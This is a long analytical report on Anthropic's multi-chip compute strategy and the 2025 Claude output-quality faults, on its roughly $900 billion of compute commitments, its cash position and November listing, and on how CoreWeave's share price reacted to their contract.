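| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |
| Share of requests | 0.8 percent at first, 16 percent in the worst hour | not published | not published |

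The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for texts of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic sent many more requests there. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked on August 31 (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic did not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests. Kellogg (2025) guessed in *Anthropic full postmortem* that the servers ran a version of the model with somewhat different training.

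The routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. One user could therefore get poor answers for a whole session while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's Bedrock, the error never affected more than 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it affected less than 0.0004 percent. For more than three weeks the problem was too small to stand out, and when complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not at first connect them with such an ordinary change.

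The corrupted output came from a wrong setting on TPU servers. An optimization meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2. Its benchmarks had missed the fault partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

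The faulty token selection had the most complicated cause. To write a token, Claude scores every possible next token and picks at random among the most probable. On TPUs, the scores are spread over several chips, and comparing every score takes time, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate operation to find the top scores.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. It later traced the problem to number formats. The model calculated its scores in bfloat16, but XLA moved some steps to 32 bits, which TPUs handle faster. In the example above, a 32-bit step would set the top score at 10.02. If a 16-bit step then looked for scores of at least 10.02, both tokens would have a score of 10 and be rejected.

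Anthropic rewrote this code in late August 2025 and removed the workaround, which it thought it no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. With certain models and certain numbers of simultaneous requests, the approximate operation returned completely wrong tokens. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether engineers had debugging tools on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

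Anthropic's privacy rules made the three faults harder to investigate because they limit engineers' access to users' conversations. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, leading to what Anthropic called a "confusing mix of reports". On September 12, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page on its status site, added Opus 3 to the affected models. Anthropic reversed the token selection change for that model the same day, according to FAUN.dev, but did not finish correcting the routing on Bedrock until September 18.

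Afterwards, Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with an exact one and moved more of the selection to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of speed. It also worked with the XLA team on the compiler bug and added tests for unexpected characters. It promised evaluations that could better distinguish a working version of Claude from a broken one. Because checks before release had not been enough, it also planned to run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers, and to build better tools for investigating complaints without weakening its privacy rules.

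The case is mixed evidence about using several kinds of chip. Two of the faults occurred only on TPUs, and the variety of platforms slowed the diagnosis. But a company that used only TPUs could have hit the same compiler bug, which would have exposed all its users. Neither TPU fault affected customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google. The routing error did not depend on the type of chip, since servers with identical chips can have different configurations.

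### Gains and costs

Using four kinds of chip mainly improved Anthropic's supply of computing power, because it could buy from almost anyone with machines to offer. But the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the leading accelerators for all four chip designers, and all four depend on the same few makers of fast memory. Converge Digest therefore overstates the gain when it writes that Anthropic has freed itself from any single supply-chain bottleneck.

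Matching work to chips can also save money. To write a token, a chip has to read the parameters it needs from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis found in September 2025 that Trainium had a cost advantage per unit of memory speed, and later called it attractive for inference and reinforcement learning. Reading a long prompt depends more on arithmetic speed, because the chip can process many tokens each time it reads the parameters. A different chip may therefore be cheaper for that work. Anthropic has not published its costs by chip, and its actual savings are unknown.

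The effect on bargaining power is harder to see. Liang (2026), in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power*, argued that Anthropic's approach weakens Nvidia's bargaining position. In principle, a customer that can switch to TPUs has less reason to accept a high price for GPUs. But CoreWeave's prices for older Nvidia chips still rose sharply in 2026, so any such pressure was too weak to keep rental prices down in a shortage.

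The amount of testing grows with the number of combinations of chip, model and configuration. With five models, two configurations and three kinds of chip, engineers have 30 combinations to check, and a fourth kind of chip makes it 40. They also have to test each combination with different numbers of simultaneous requests, because the token selection bug appeared only with certain numbers.

Writing the software for a new type of chip is becoming much faster. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* that adding a new type of chip used to take Anthropic up to 12 months. In November 2026, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, Tom Brown, told investors that Claude Mythos Preview had added an AMD chip in three days. The model wrote or adapted nearly all the kernels, with "basically no human intervention".

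In three days, Anthropic got one model to read prompts on AMD's MI355X chips at a useful speed, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026). That is only part of a full move, and it does not include training. AMD may also have been an unusually easy case, because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source, which SemiAnalysis considers an advantage when AI agents do the programming. A kernel that runs fast can still give slightly wrong answers. Anthropic's tests missed the faults of 2025, so it will need better tests if Claude can produce new kernels in days.

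Anthropic has nevertheless committed further to using several kinds of chip. In July 2026, AMD announced that Anthropic, which already used AMD's MI355X chips, would install the newer MI455X, and that the two companies would use Claude to improve AMD's software. In August, Anthropic confirmed that it was designing its own chip. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*, the company said that hardware from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD would remain central.

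### What CoreWeave's machines require

CoreWeave's chips needed much less new software than a type Anthropic had never used, because by April 2026 Anthropic already had kernels, number formats and tests for Nvidia's GPUs. It had been serving customers on them since at least the previous summer. At the old pace, adapting Claude to an unfamiliar chip could have taken up to a year, longer than the nine months CoreWeave had to make its first delivery.

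Michael Intrator promised several generations of Nvidia chips. Anthropic is familiar with Nvidia chips, but kernels tuned for one generation do not make full use of the next, so it will need to retune its software for any Vera Rubin machines it gets. It can also use that work on the Nvidia capacity it rents from Microsoft, Nscale and others.

A new cloud also has its own network, storage and system for starting jobs and replacing broken machines. Anthropic has to connect these to its own tools and measure how the cluster performs under load. It also has to make sure nobody at the new site can copy Claude's parameters, which are among the company's most valuable assets. Neither company is known to have described this work at CoreWeave, so its cost and duration are uncertain. An experienced customer seems more likely to need weeks or a few months than a year.

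Finally, Anthropic has to add the new servers to its routing. The routing error of 2025 began when requests reached servers with the wrong configuration, and that can happen again whenever Anthropic opens a new pool of servers, even if it has used the same chips for years. The usual precaution is to send a new pool a small share of traffic first and compare its answers with those from established pools. But in 2025 Anthropic went more than three weeks without noticing an error that affected 0.8 percent of requests, so a small trial will catch such a fault only if the comparison is sensitive enough.

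## What Anthropic owes its suppliers and whether it can pay

By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed about $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. Its third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion. Anthropic has enough cash to pay its bills for the next year even if its sales fall sharply. The bills rise steeply after that, and from late 2027 it will need roughly twice its present revenue to cover them.

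### How a minimum commitment binds

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums whether or not it uses their machines. Sean took the terms below from the prospectus as Anthropic amended it on November 2, 2026, and calculated the yearly averages by assuming even spending.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
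| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7 billion |
| Total | $276.2 billion | | about $34 billion |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it owes a true-up for the difference. The size of the true-up depends on the period over which the contract measures spending. Suppose the minimum is $11 billion a year, and Anthropic uses $8 billion of capacity in one year and $14 billion in the next. If the contract tests each year separately, Anthropic owes a $3 billion true-up for the first year and pays $25 billion over the two years. If the contract tests only the two-year total, Anthropic has met the $22 billion minimum and owes no true-up.

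Until Anthropic reaches the minimum, using more capacity adds nothing to its bill, so if its customers left, it would probably give the machines that had served them to its researchers instead of leaving them idle. That would be of some use to Anthropic, but it would bring in no money to pay the supplier.

Anthropic cannot end these contracts just because business is bad. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious ("material") breach and doesn't fix it. The Microsoft contract has a similar exception for breach and another for late delivery.

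### When the supplier is late

Microsoft is to deliver its capacity in tranches, or blocks, and Anthropic can cancel any tranche that Microsoft has not delivered. If the $44.9 billion covered ten equal tranches and Microsoft failed to deliver two, Anthropic could cancel about $9 billion of the commitment and would still owe the other $36 billion. This right may prove useful because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Microsoft did not connect the delay with Anthropic.

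Anthropic's right to cancel is broader with Lambda, because the missed lease deadline lets Anthropic cancel the whole $34.9 billion contract. Patience wrote that as much as $44.6 billion with Nscale depends on financing that Nscale had not found by mid-November.

Under these rights, Anthropic could cancel a late tranche and stop owing for it, but it would still need the machines, and in a shortage it might have to pay more for them elsewhere. That is a reason to accept a delay, as CoreWeave's customer did in 2025.

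### The SpaceX exit clause

SpaceX's contract is much easier to leave. According to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, the terms made public in May 2026 gave either side a 90-day exit. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces the right to cancel to SpaceX's prospectus. The agreements have since grown to as much as $120.5 billion, and the 90-day exit is now available only from early 2027.

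Once that right starts, Anthropic is committed for only about three months at a time, which comes to about $9.3 billion at the full rate of $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic will pay CoreWeave the $120.5 billion if both companies stay in the agreement to the end, but it owes Amazon the $110 billion in nearly all circumstances.

### Why the published totals differ

Press reports have put Anthropic's total computing commitments at between $145 billion and $900 billion. The lowest figure comes from InterCapital, which counted the agreements with Amazon, Google and SpaceX. Amazon's $100 billion and SpaceX's $45 billion add up to $145 billion, so InterCapital must have counted the Google agreement, whose price was not public, as zero.

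The later totals come from successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus:

| Version | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential draft, reported in September 2026 | at least $518 billion | expected spending with six partners over a decade |
| October 26 | at least $475 billion | cloud purchases from the main suppliers |
| October 26 | up to $750 billion | the same purchases plus chip leases |
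| October 26 | roughly $800 billion | computing commitments, rounded |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | all purchase commitments and leases |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | all purchase commitments and leases |

The $518 billion figure appears in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, a Reuters story about the confidential draft. That September figure was what Anthropic expected to spend. The $475 billion that Kahn reported a month later was the minimum it had promised to spend, so the lower number doesn't mean Anthropic cut back.

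The two larger October figures differ because readers had to add up the total themselves. Rijo noted that Anthropic left it blank until November 2. Kahn's $750 billion is $275 billion more than the cloud purchases alone, which matches the sum of two items in the prospectus, $125.2 billion of rent on leased chips and up to $150 billion for TPU capacity to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the prospectus, gave the rounded $800 billion.

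Anthropic left the future TPU capacity out of its table of obligations, according to Sean. Without that capacity, Kahn's total would be about $600 billion, nearly $300 billion less than the official figure of November 2. Leases on buildings and power probably make up much of the gap. The payments run until 2045, long after the cloud contracts and chip leases end, and some of Anthropic's building and power agreements last 20 years. Smaller suppliers and contracts signed in October would account for some of the rest. If the official figure excludes the future TPU capacity, Anthropic's expected spending is above $1 trillion.

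Most of the $5.5 billion increase between November 2 and November 10 came from Microsoft's minimum, which rose from $44.9 billion to $49.2 billion.

Anthropic may never have to pay some of the total. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reported that $213.8 billion was subject to conditions or termination rights, which leaves about $682 billion that is harder to avoid. The contracts with SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda come to about $200 billion, so they may make up most of the $213.8 billion.

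### Where CoreWeave falls

Anthropic does not name CoreWeave in the prospectus, but the November total of $895.4 billion covers all signed purchase commitments, so it should include any minimum that Anthropic owes CoreWeave. Based on CoreWeave's backlog, that contract is worth an estimated $21 billion at most, or 2.3 percent of the total.

CoreWeave's share cannot be found by subtraction, because the $475 billion evidently leaves out some suppliers and CoreWeave could be one of them. Nscale and Lambda account for about $80 billion of the $85 billion in cloud purchases that is not for the four largest suppliers. That leaves about $5 billion for everyone else, but Akamai's contract alone is worth $11.6 billion.

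### Customers who can leave

Kahn objects in Fortune that Anthropic has committed itself for years while its customers have not. About $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. If a competitor releases a better model, a software company can switch to it within days, but Anthropic still has to pay Google and Amazon.

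A second danger is that competition might force Anthropic to charge less per token. If customers kept using Claude as much as before, Anthropic's revenue would fall but it would need the same number of machines.

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments and that it expects growth to slow. It has been offering businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with minimum purchases. At the end of June, it had contracts for about $10.8 billion of services it hadn't yet delivered. That is less than its second-quarter revenue and covers only a small part of what it owes.

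The third quarter gave some support to Kahn's argument. Revenue growth slowed to 47 percent, from 144 percent in the second quarter. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to Anthropic's models losing ground to OpenAI's in practical use, and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. Customers therefore seem to respond quickly when a competitor improves. But revenue still rose by $5.4 billion in three months, so the quarter does not show customers leaving in large numbers.

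Other figures suggest that most customers are staying. Rijo reported that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in over $1 million in the preceding twelve months. These figures cover only past spending, and customers remain free to spend less or leave.

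### The bill for the next twelve months

As of November 2, Anthropic was committed to paying $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. That is slightly more than its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion would come to over a year, $67.8 billion. Its computing costs in that quarter were $9.86 billion, or $39.4 billion a year. The committed payments would be more than three-quarters higher than that, even if Anthropic orders nothing else.

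Anthropic also has to pay its staff and cover other expenses. Its operating loss of $567 million implies total costs of about $17.5 billion in the third quarter. Subtracting computing and a $2.0 billion noncash charge for matching employees' donations leaves about $5.7 billion, or $22.7 billion a year. In the table, these other costs stay at that rate, and Anthropic starts with the $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments it had on September 30.

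| | Revenue stays flat | Revenue falls by a fifth | Revenue falls by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $67.8 billion | $54.3 billion | $33.9 billion |
| Commitments due | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
| Other costs | $22.7 billion | $22.7 billion | $22.7 billion |
| Shortfall | $24.7 billion | $38.2 billion | $58.6 billion |
| Cash left after a year | $107.2 billion | $93.7 billion | $73.3 billion |

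Anthropic could therefore pay for the year out of savings even if it lost half its revenue on the first day. To break even, it would need revenue of about $92.5 billion, 36 percent above the third-quarter rate. Revenue growth of about 13 percent per quarter would be enough.

The calculation is rough. It assumes that Anthropic rents no more capacity at short notice, although it spent $5.0 billion on such capacity in the third quarter. It also assumes that other costs stay level, although the company is growing fast. But some of those other costs are probably share-based pay, which uses no cash. Anthropic also had another $14.8 billion of undrawn credit, and Broadcom's loans can cover some of the rent on leased chips.

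Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but almost all of it came from revaluing notes that Amazon can convert into shares. When Anthropic's value rises, the notes are worth more, and accounting rules treat the increase as a cost to Anthropic even though no money leaves the company. Mowshowitz pointed out that its cash flow for the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion, and that it still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Anthropic had needed little of that cash so far, but its computing bill for those six months was only $8.9 billion.

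### The stock market listing

The listing in November nearly doubled Anthropic's cash. On November 17, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares, including some from existing holders, at $70 to $78 each. A day later Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number to 980 million, evidently because demand was stronger than it had expected.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 under the symbol ANT. They opened at $111.50 and briefly reached $114.99, according to CBS News. They lost much of that gain during the day and closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The wider American market was at a seven-month low that day.

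The share sale totaled $93.5 billion, up from the record $81.3 billion reported at the time, because the banks that managed it used their option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic received about $91.6 billion of the total, and the existing holders who sold shares received the rest (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately, at the same price, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. These companies or their affiliates supply computing capacity, chips or parts, so they stand to gain if Anthropic keeps buying. Google's purchase may have reduced the further financing it had offered, since its agreement allowed for a reduction if it bought shares in the listing. Amazon and CoreWeave were not among the buyers.

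Adding the $117.6 billion from both sales to the September balance gives about $249.5 billion, not counting the banks' fees or any money Anthropic earned or spent after September. Even without revenue, this would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over.

Anthropic can also raise more money by selling new shares. At the offer price the company was worth close to $1.5 trillion, so selling shares worth 5 percent of that would raise about $75 billion. But investors would pay far less for the shares after a collapse in revenue, which is when Anthropic would most need the money.

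### The bill to the end of 2030

Suppliers deliver in stages, so Anthropic doesn't owe the full yearly amounts at once. This gives it time to grow, but its later bills will be larger than the present one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports, citing the November 10 amendment, that $70.7 billion is due in the first twelve months and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, Anthropic will owe about $381 billion between October 2027 and December 2030, or $117 billion a year.

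If its other costs stayed at their present level, Anthropic would then need about $140 billion of revenue a year, slightly more than double the third-quarter rate. Its quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter, from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion, so doubling in about a year would be a sharp slowdown in growth.

But if revenue stayed flat, Anthropic would take in about $288 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030 and owe $548 billion in commitments and other costs. The shortfall of $260 billion is slightly more than its cash after the listing. If revenue fell by a fifth and didn't recover, the shortfall would be about $317 billion, and Anthropic would have to find $68 billion beyond that cash.

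Anthropic could save some of that money by canceling contracts. If the commitments include the full SpaceX fees, leaving the SpaceX contract in mid-2027 would save roughly $37 billion a year until 2029, enough to close most or all of the $68 billion gap. Anthropic would lose the machines, but with falling sales it would need fewer of them. It would still owe the minimums to Amazon and Google, as well as about $449 billion of commitments due after 2030.

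Kahn's mismatch is real, but Anthropic has enough cash to cover it for several years, so it could survive a bad year. The larger risk is that growth stops permanently soon after Anthropic signs contracts for even more capacity.

For now, Anthropic seems to have too little capacity. Patience cited a November survey by Futurum in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said that usage limits or capacity caps had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini. Some of those limits come from the plans customers chose, so the survey does not measure the shortage directly. It suggests that many customers would use Claude more if they could, but repeated limits may also push them toward competitors.

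### What a long contract is worth when prices rise

A long contract is a burden if Anthropic needs less capacity, but it can save money if the price of capacity rises. If CoreWeave's 10 percent price increase late in the third quarter of 2026 applied on top of the 25 percent increase in July, the total increase was 37.5 percent. Machines that a customer had locked in for $1 billion a year in the spring would then have cost about $1.375 billion a year under a new contract by the end of September.

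How much that customer gains over five years depends on future prices. The table compares its $5 billion contract with the cost of renting the same machines at each year's market price, starting from the higher price.

| Market price after the increases | Five years at market price | Effect of the contract |
|---|---|---|
| stays level | $6.9 billion | saves $1.9 billion |
| falls 16 percent a year | $5.0 billion | none |
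| falls 30 percent a year | $3.8 billion | costs $1.2 billion |

Chips normally lose value as faster ones appear, so a fall of 16 percent a year would not be unusual. But in 2026 even CoreWeave's older chips became more expensive to rent. As long as the shortage lasts, customers with long fixed-price contracts are better off than those without them.

According to its accounts, Anthropic paid a premium for its $5.0 billion of short-term capacity in the third quarter, but it did not say how much. If the premium was also 37.5 percent, the same capacity would have cost about $3.6 billion under a long contract, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $0.8 billion instead of a loss.

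Rising rental prices also give suppliers a reason to leave. One with a 90-day exit, such as SpaceX, can threaten to rent its machines to a higher bidder, but one bound for ten years cannot, so Anthropic's long contracts save it money when strong demand raises prices. If demand for AI fell, rental prices would probably fall too, and those contracts would leave Anthropic paying above the market rate for machines it no longer needed.

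Anthropic signed with CoreWeave three months before the July price increase. The companies have not said whether the contract fixed the price at signing. If it did, Anthropic avoided the increase even on machines that CoreWeave had not yet delivered, and CoreWeave gave up the extra income.

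## How CoreWeave's share price reacted

CoreWeave's shares closed at $102 on April 10, 2026, the day the company announced its agreement with Anthropic, up 10.87 percent from $92 the day before, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, April 10* (2026). They rose even though investors did not know the contract's price or length. By early December, the shares had fallen to about $48.

### April 10, hour by hour

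The shares rose fast in the morning and lost part of the gain before the close. Many headlines gave the larger, earlier gain because journalists wrote them while the market was still open.

| April 10 | Share price | Change from $92 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | $93.44 | 1.6% |
| Early trading | about $96 | about 4% |
| Peak, by 11 a.m. | $105.90 | 15.1% |
| Afternoon | about $103 | 12% |
| Close | $102 | 10.87% |

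The 4 percent figure comes from Sophia's (2026) Reuters report, *CoreWeave strikes AI cloud deal with Anthropic, shares rise*. The opening, peak and afternoon prices come from Moadel's *CoreWeave Rockets 12% on Anthropic Deal*. The widely quoted gain of 12 percent or more was therefore measured during the day. The "over 13%" gain in Ranasinghe's (2026) *CoreWeave Stock Surged Over 13% On Deal With Anthropic* was also measured during the day and was still below the peak. The closing price is the better measure here because the day's index figures are also measured from close to close.

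Investors traded 78.7 million CoreWeave shares that day, nearly three times the three-month average of 27.1 million. Trading peaked at 10:30 a.m., when more than 4.4 million shares changed hands in 15 minutes. A few large orders are unlikely to have moved the price amid such heavy trading. But trading had already been heavy on April 9, at 65 million shares, so some investors were probably still responding to that day's news.

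### What the rise was worth

CoreWeave's share price rose by about $10, which increased the company's value by about $5.5 billion, based on an estimated 550 million shares. trend.at's *US-Cloud-Anbieter CoreWeave übertrifft Erwartungen* (2026) valued the company at $27 billion on November 10, when a share cost about $49, which implies 550 million shares. The 2025 listing valued it at about $23 billion at $40 a share, which implies 575 million.

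Anthropic's payments are revenue, not profit, and CoreWeave has to buy chips and electricity and pay its lenders out of them. In November, CoreWeave forecast adjusted operating income, a measure of profit before interest, of $1.275 billion to $1.375 billion for 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). That is about 10 cents per dollar of forecast revenue.

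At that margin, even a contract at the estimated ceiling of $21 billion would earn about $2.1 billion over its life. To earn $5.5 billion, it would need a margin of 26 percent, or 81 percent at the unconfirmed value of $6.8 billion. A single contract may well earn more than the company's average, which includes the costs of newly opened data centers. But much of the profit would arrive years later, and investors pay less for distant profits.

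Investors were therefore probably paying for more than the contract itself. They may have expected Anthropic to expand the contract or other AI developers to sign similar ones. Some of the buying on April 10 may also have been a delayed response to the Meta expansion, which CoreWeave had announced the day before.

### Separating the stock from the market

Economists often use an event study to estimate how much a piece of news changed a company's value. They first estimate what the shares would have done without the news, using their past relationship with the wider market, and then subtract that from what the shares did. The difference is the abnormal return:

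abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the stock's usual daily drift, and β is its sensitivity to the market, so a stock with a β of 2 usually rises 2 percent when the market rises 1 percent. Researchers normally estimate both from several months of ordinary trading days before the event.

The simplest version sets α to zero and β to one, so it subtracts the market's return from the stock's. The table uses two American indexes to represent the market, the S&P 500 of large companies and the Nasdaq Composite, which has a larger share of technology companies. The figures for April 9 come from The Motley Fool (2026).

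| | April 9 | April 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | +3.49% | +10.87% |
| S&P 500 | +0.61% | −0.10% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +0.83% | +0.35% |
| Abnormal return against the S&P 500 | 2.88 points | 10.97 points |
| Abnormal return against the Nasdaq | 2.66 points | 10.52 points |

Nearly all of the rise in CoreWeave's share price on April 10 was specific to the company. The market barely moved that day, so the choice of β makes little difference. With a β of 2, the abnormal return would be 11.07 percentage points against the S&P 500 and 10.17 against the Nasdaq.

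Based on the Nasdaq figures and 550 million shares, CoreWeave gained about $1.3 billion of abnormal value on April 9 and $5.3 billion on April 10. By this measure, the $21 billion Meta contract would have been worth a quarter as much to shareholders as the Anthropic contract, which is strange because the Anthropic contract was probably smaller and had no published terms.

This may be because CoreWeave also announced on April 9 that it would borrow $1.25 billion through ordinary notes due in 2031, according to Stocktwits' *CRWV Stock Reverses Gains After Expanded $21B Deal With Meta*, and $3 billion through convertible notes. Lenders can exchange convertible notes for shares, which would reduce existing shareholders' stake in the company. Some buyers of such notes also bet against the shares to limit their risk. Both effects tend to push the price down, and Singh (2026) reported that CoreWeave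 was down 3.4 percent in morning trading despite the Meta deal. The deal's effect was therefore probably larger than the closing price suggests.

The borrowing may also have affected the share price on April 10. CoreWeave sold $3.5 billion of convertible notes instead of the planned $3 billion, according to Webull. Lenders can convert them into shares at about $119.60 each, a premium of around 30 percent, so CoreWeave set the terms from the April 9 close of $92. With the sale settled and demand stronger than expected, some of the downward pressure on the shares would have ended just as the Anthropic news came out.

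The combined abnormal return over the two days was 13 to 14 percentage points for the Meta deal, the Anthropic deal and the borrowing together. This total is more reliable than either day's figure, but it can't be used to determine how much each piece of news contributed.

Chance is also hard to rule out with a single event. If CoreWeave's abnormal returns on ordinary days had a standard deviation of 5 points, a plausible figure for such a volatile stock, the April 10 return would be unusual, at about two standard deviations from normal, but the April 9 return would be only half a standard deviation away, which is common. A study of fifty similar contracts could average out such noise.

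A broad index may also fail to reflect news that affects only AI companies. The chip manufacturer TSMC reported that day that its first-quarter revenue had risen 35 percent, which was good news for the whole industry. But cloud stocks did not surge as a group. Amazon rose 2.02 percent, and Microsoft fell 0.59 percent.

### Analysts' views of the deal

Most of the analysts quoted after the announcement liked the agreement. Roth Capital called the Meta and Anthropic deals "unusual and remarkable", even by AI standards, according to Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWV Stock Surge More Than 8% Today?*. On April 13, Bank of America raised its price target, its estimate of a share's near-term value, from $100 to $120. It said the new contracts made CoreWeave's growth easier to predict, the Miami Herald reported. Macquarie raised its target from $90 to $125 and began recommending the shares.

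The Motley Fool wrote that investors liked the deal because it added another customer to CoreWeave's short customer list. That benefit did not depend on the contract's price, which may help explain why investors reacted so strongly without knowing the price.

Evercore ISI kept its $120 target and also praised the deals for making revenue more predictable. It estimated a backlog of nearly $88 billion, which seems to be CoreWeave's whole backlog at the end of 2025, $66.8 billion, plus Meta's $21 billion, with nothing included for Anthropic. Barchart's *Should You Chase the Rally in CoreWeave Stock* reported the estimate as the backlog from the Anthropic and Meta agreements alone, which must be wrong.

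The sceptics were more worried about CoreWeave's finances and share price than about Anthropic as a customer. Parameter reported that Morningstar kept its fair value estimate at $97 and considered the shares fairly priced after their rise on April 9. The next day, the shares closed about 5 percent above that estimate. Moadel welcomed the deal but pointed to CoreWeave's $21 billion of long-term debt and its plan to spend $30 billion to $35 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. With expected revenue of $12 billion to $13 billion, CoreWeave would invest about $2.60 for every dollar of sales.

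Analysts' average price target changed much less than the share price. Moadel reported an average target of $120 on April 10, and Stocktwits reported one of $123.50 the following week, while the shares rose from $92 to about $110. Of the 33 analysts who covered CoreWeave, 21 recommended buying.

### From $110 to $48

The rise to $110 included a gain of more than 8 percent in one day, as analysts raised their forecasts to reflect the two deals. The rise did not last. The table shows later prices; those marked "about" are rounded or calculated from reported percentages.

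| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with April 10 close |
|---|---|---|
| Week of April 13 | about $110 | +8% |
| November 10 | about $49 | −52% |
| November 11 | about $61 | −40% |
| November 13 | $53.13 | −48% |
| Low in the week to November 20 | about $40 | −61% |
| Early December | about $48 | −53% |

Most of the decline came in October, when CoreWeave lost more than 40 percent of its value. On October 13, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart on X showing the high yield on $1.25 billion of CoreWeave's bonds, a sign that lenders were worried. Elon Musk replied "Yikes". The shares fell more than 15.5 percent the next day, according to *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026).

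BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) described the bonds that worried investors as issued in April and due in 2031, so they appear to be the notes CoreWeave announced the day before the Anthropic deal. Investors overlooked the borrowing in April because of the new contracts, but by October they were worried about the debt even though CoreWeave still had those contracts.

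Intrator told employees in a memo that there would be times when the market "misunderstands and acts irrationally", and said the backlog more than covered the debt. The shares still lost 25.2 percent that week. On October 19 they rose more than 7 percent during the day but ended 0.4 percent lower, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 0.4% as Nasdaq Climbs After AI Selloff* (2026), which also mentioned an upgrade from Goldman Sachs.

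CoreWeave's shares fell again on October 30, by about 11 percent. Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9% as Hyperscaler Spending Jitters Rattle AI*, attributed the fall to signals from Microsoft and Alphabet about their spending, which made traders worry that the largest buyers of computing capacity might cut back. trend.at also cited worries that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would bring stricter rules for data centers and that Microsoft was supervising some GPU cloud projects more closely.

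CoreWeave published its third-quarter results after the market closed on November 10. Revenue was about 3 percent above the $3.55 billion that analysts had expected, and the company raised its forecasts for the year. The next day the shares rose 24.7 percent, their biggest one-day gain since June 2025. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Adds 400 Points as CoreWeave Earnings Revive the AI Trade* attributed the rise to the results and Intrator's plans for cheaper borrowing. Kiplinger called the loss of $1.27 a share smaller than expected, but Wheatley gave an expected loss of $1.16, which would make it larger. If Wheatley is right, investors cared more about sales and debt than about the loss.

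More than half of that gain disappeared within two days. On November 12, reports that CoreWeave was seeking at least $4 billion of new loans to refinance debt revived worry about its finances, according to 金融界's *美股异动丨CoreWeave盘前跌超7%，据报拟发行40亿美元投资级别债券* (2026). The banks D.A. Davidson, Stifel and Mizuho also cut their price targets, from $100 to $45, $120 to $60 and $88 to $68 respectively. The shares were down 16.8 percent at one point that morning, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Trading Snapshot Shows 16.8% Stock Loss at $50.75* (2026).

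Analysts now disagreed far more than they had in April. Paul Meeks of Freedom Capital Markets used his estimates for 2027 and 2028 to set a price target of $151, more than three times D.A. Davidson's. Truist thought the worries about financing were exaggerated because higher prices and larger customer prepayments would reduce CoreWeave's need to borrow.

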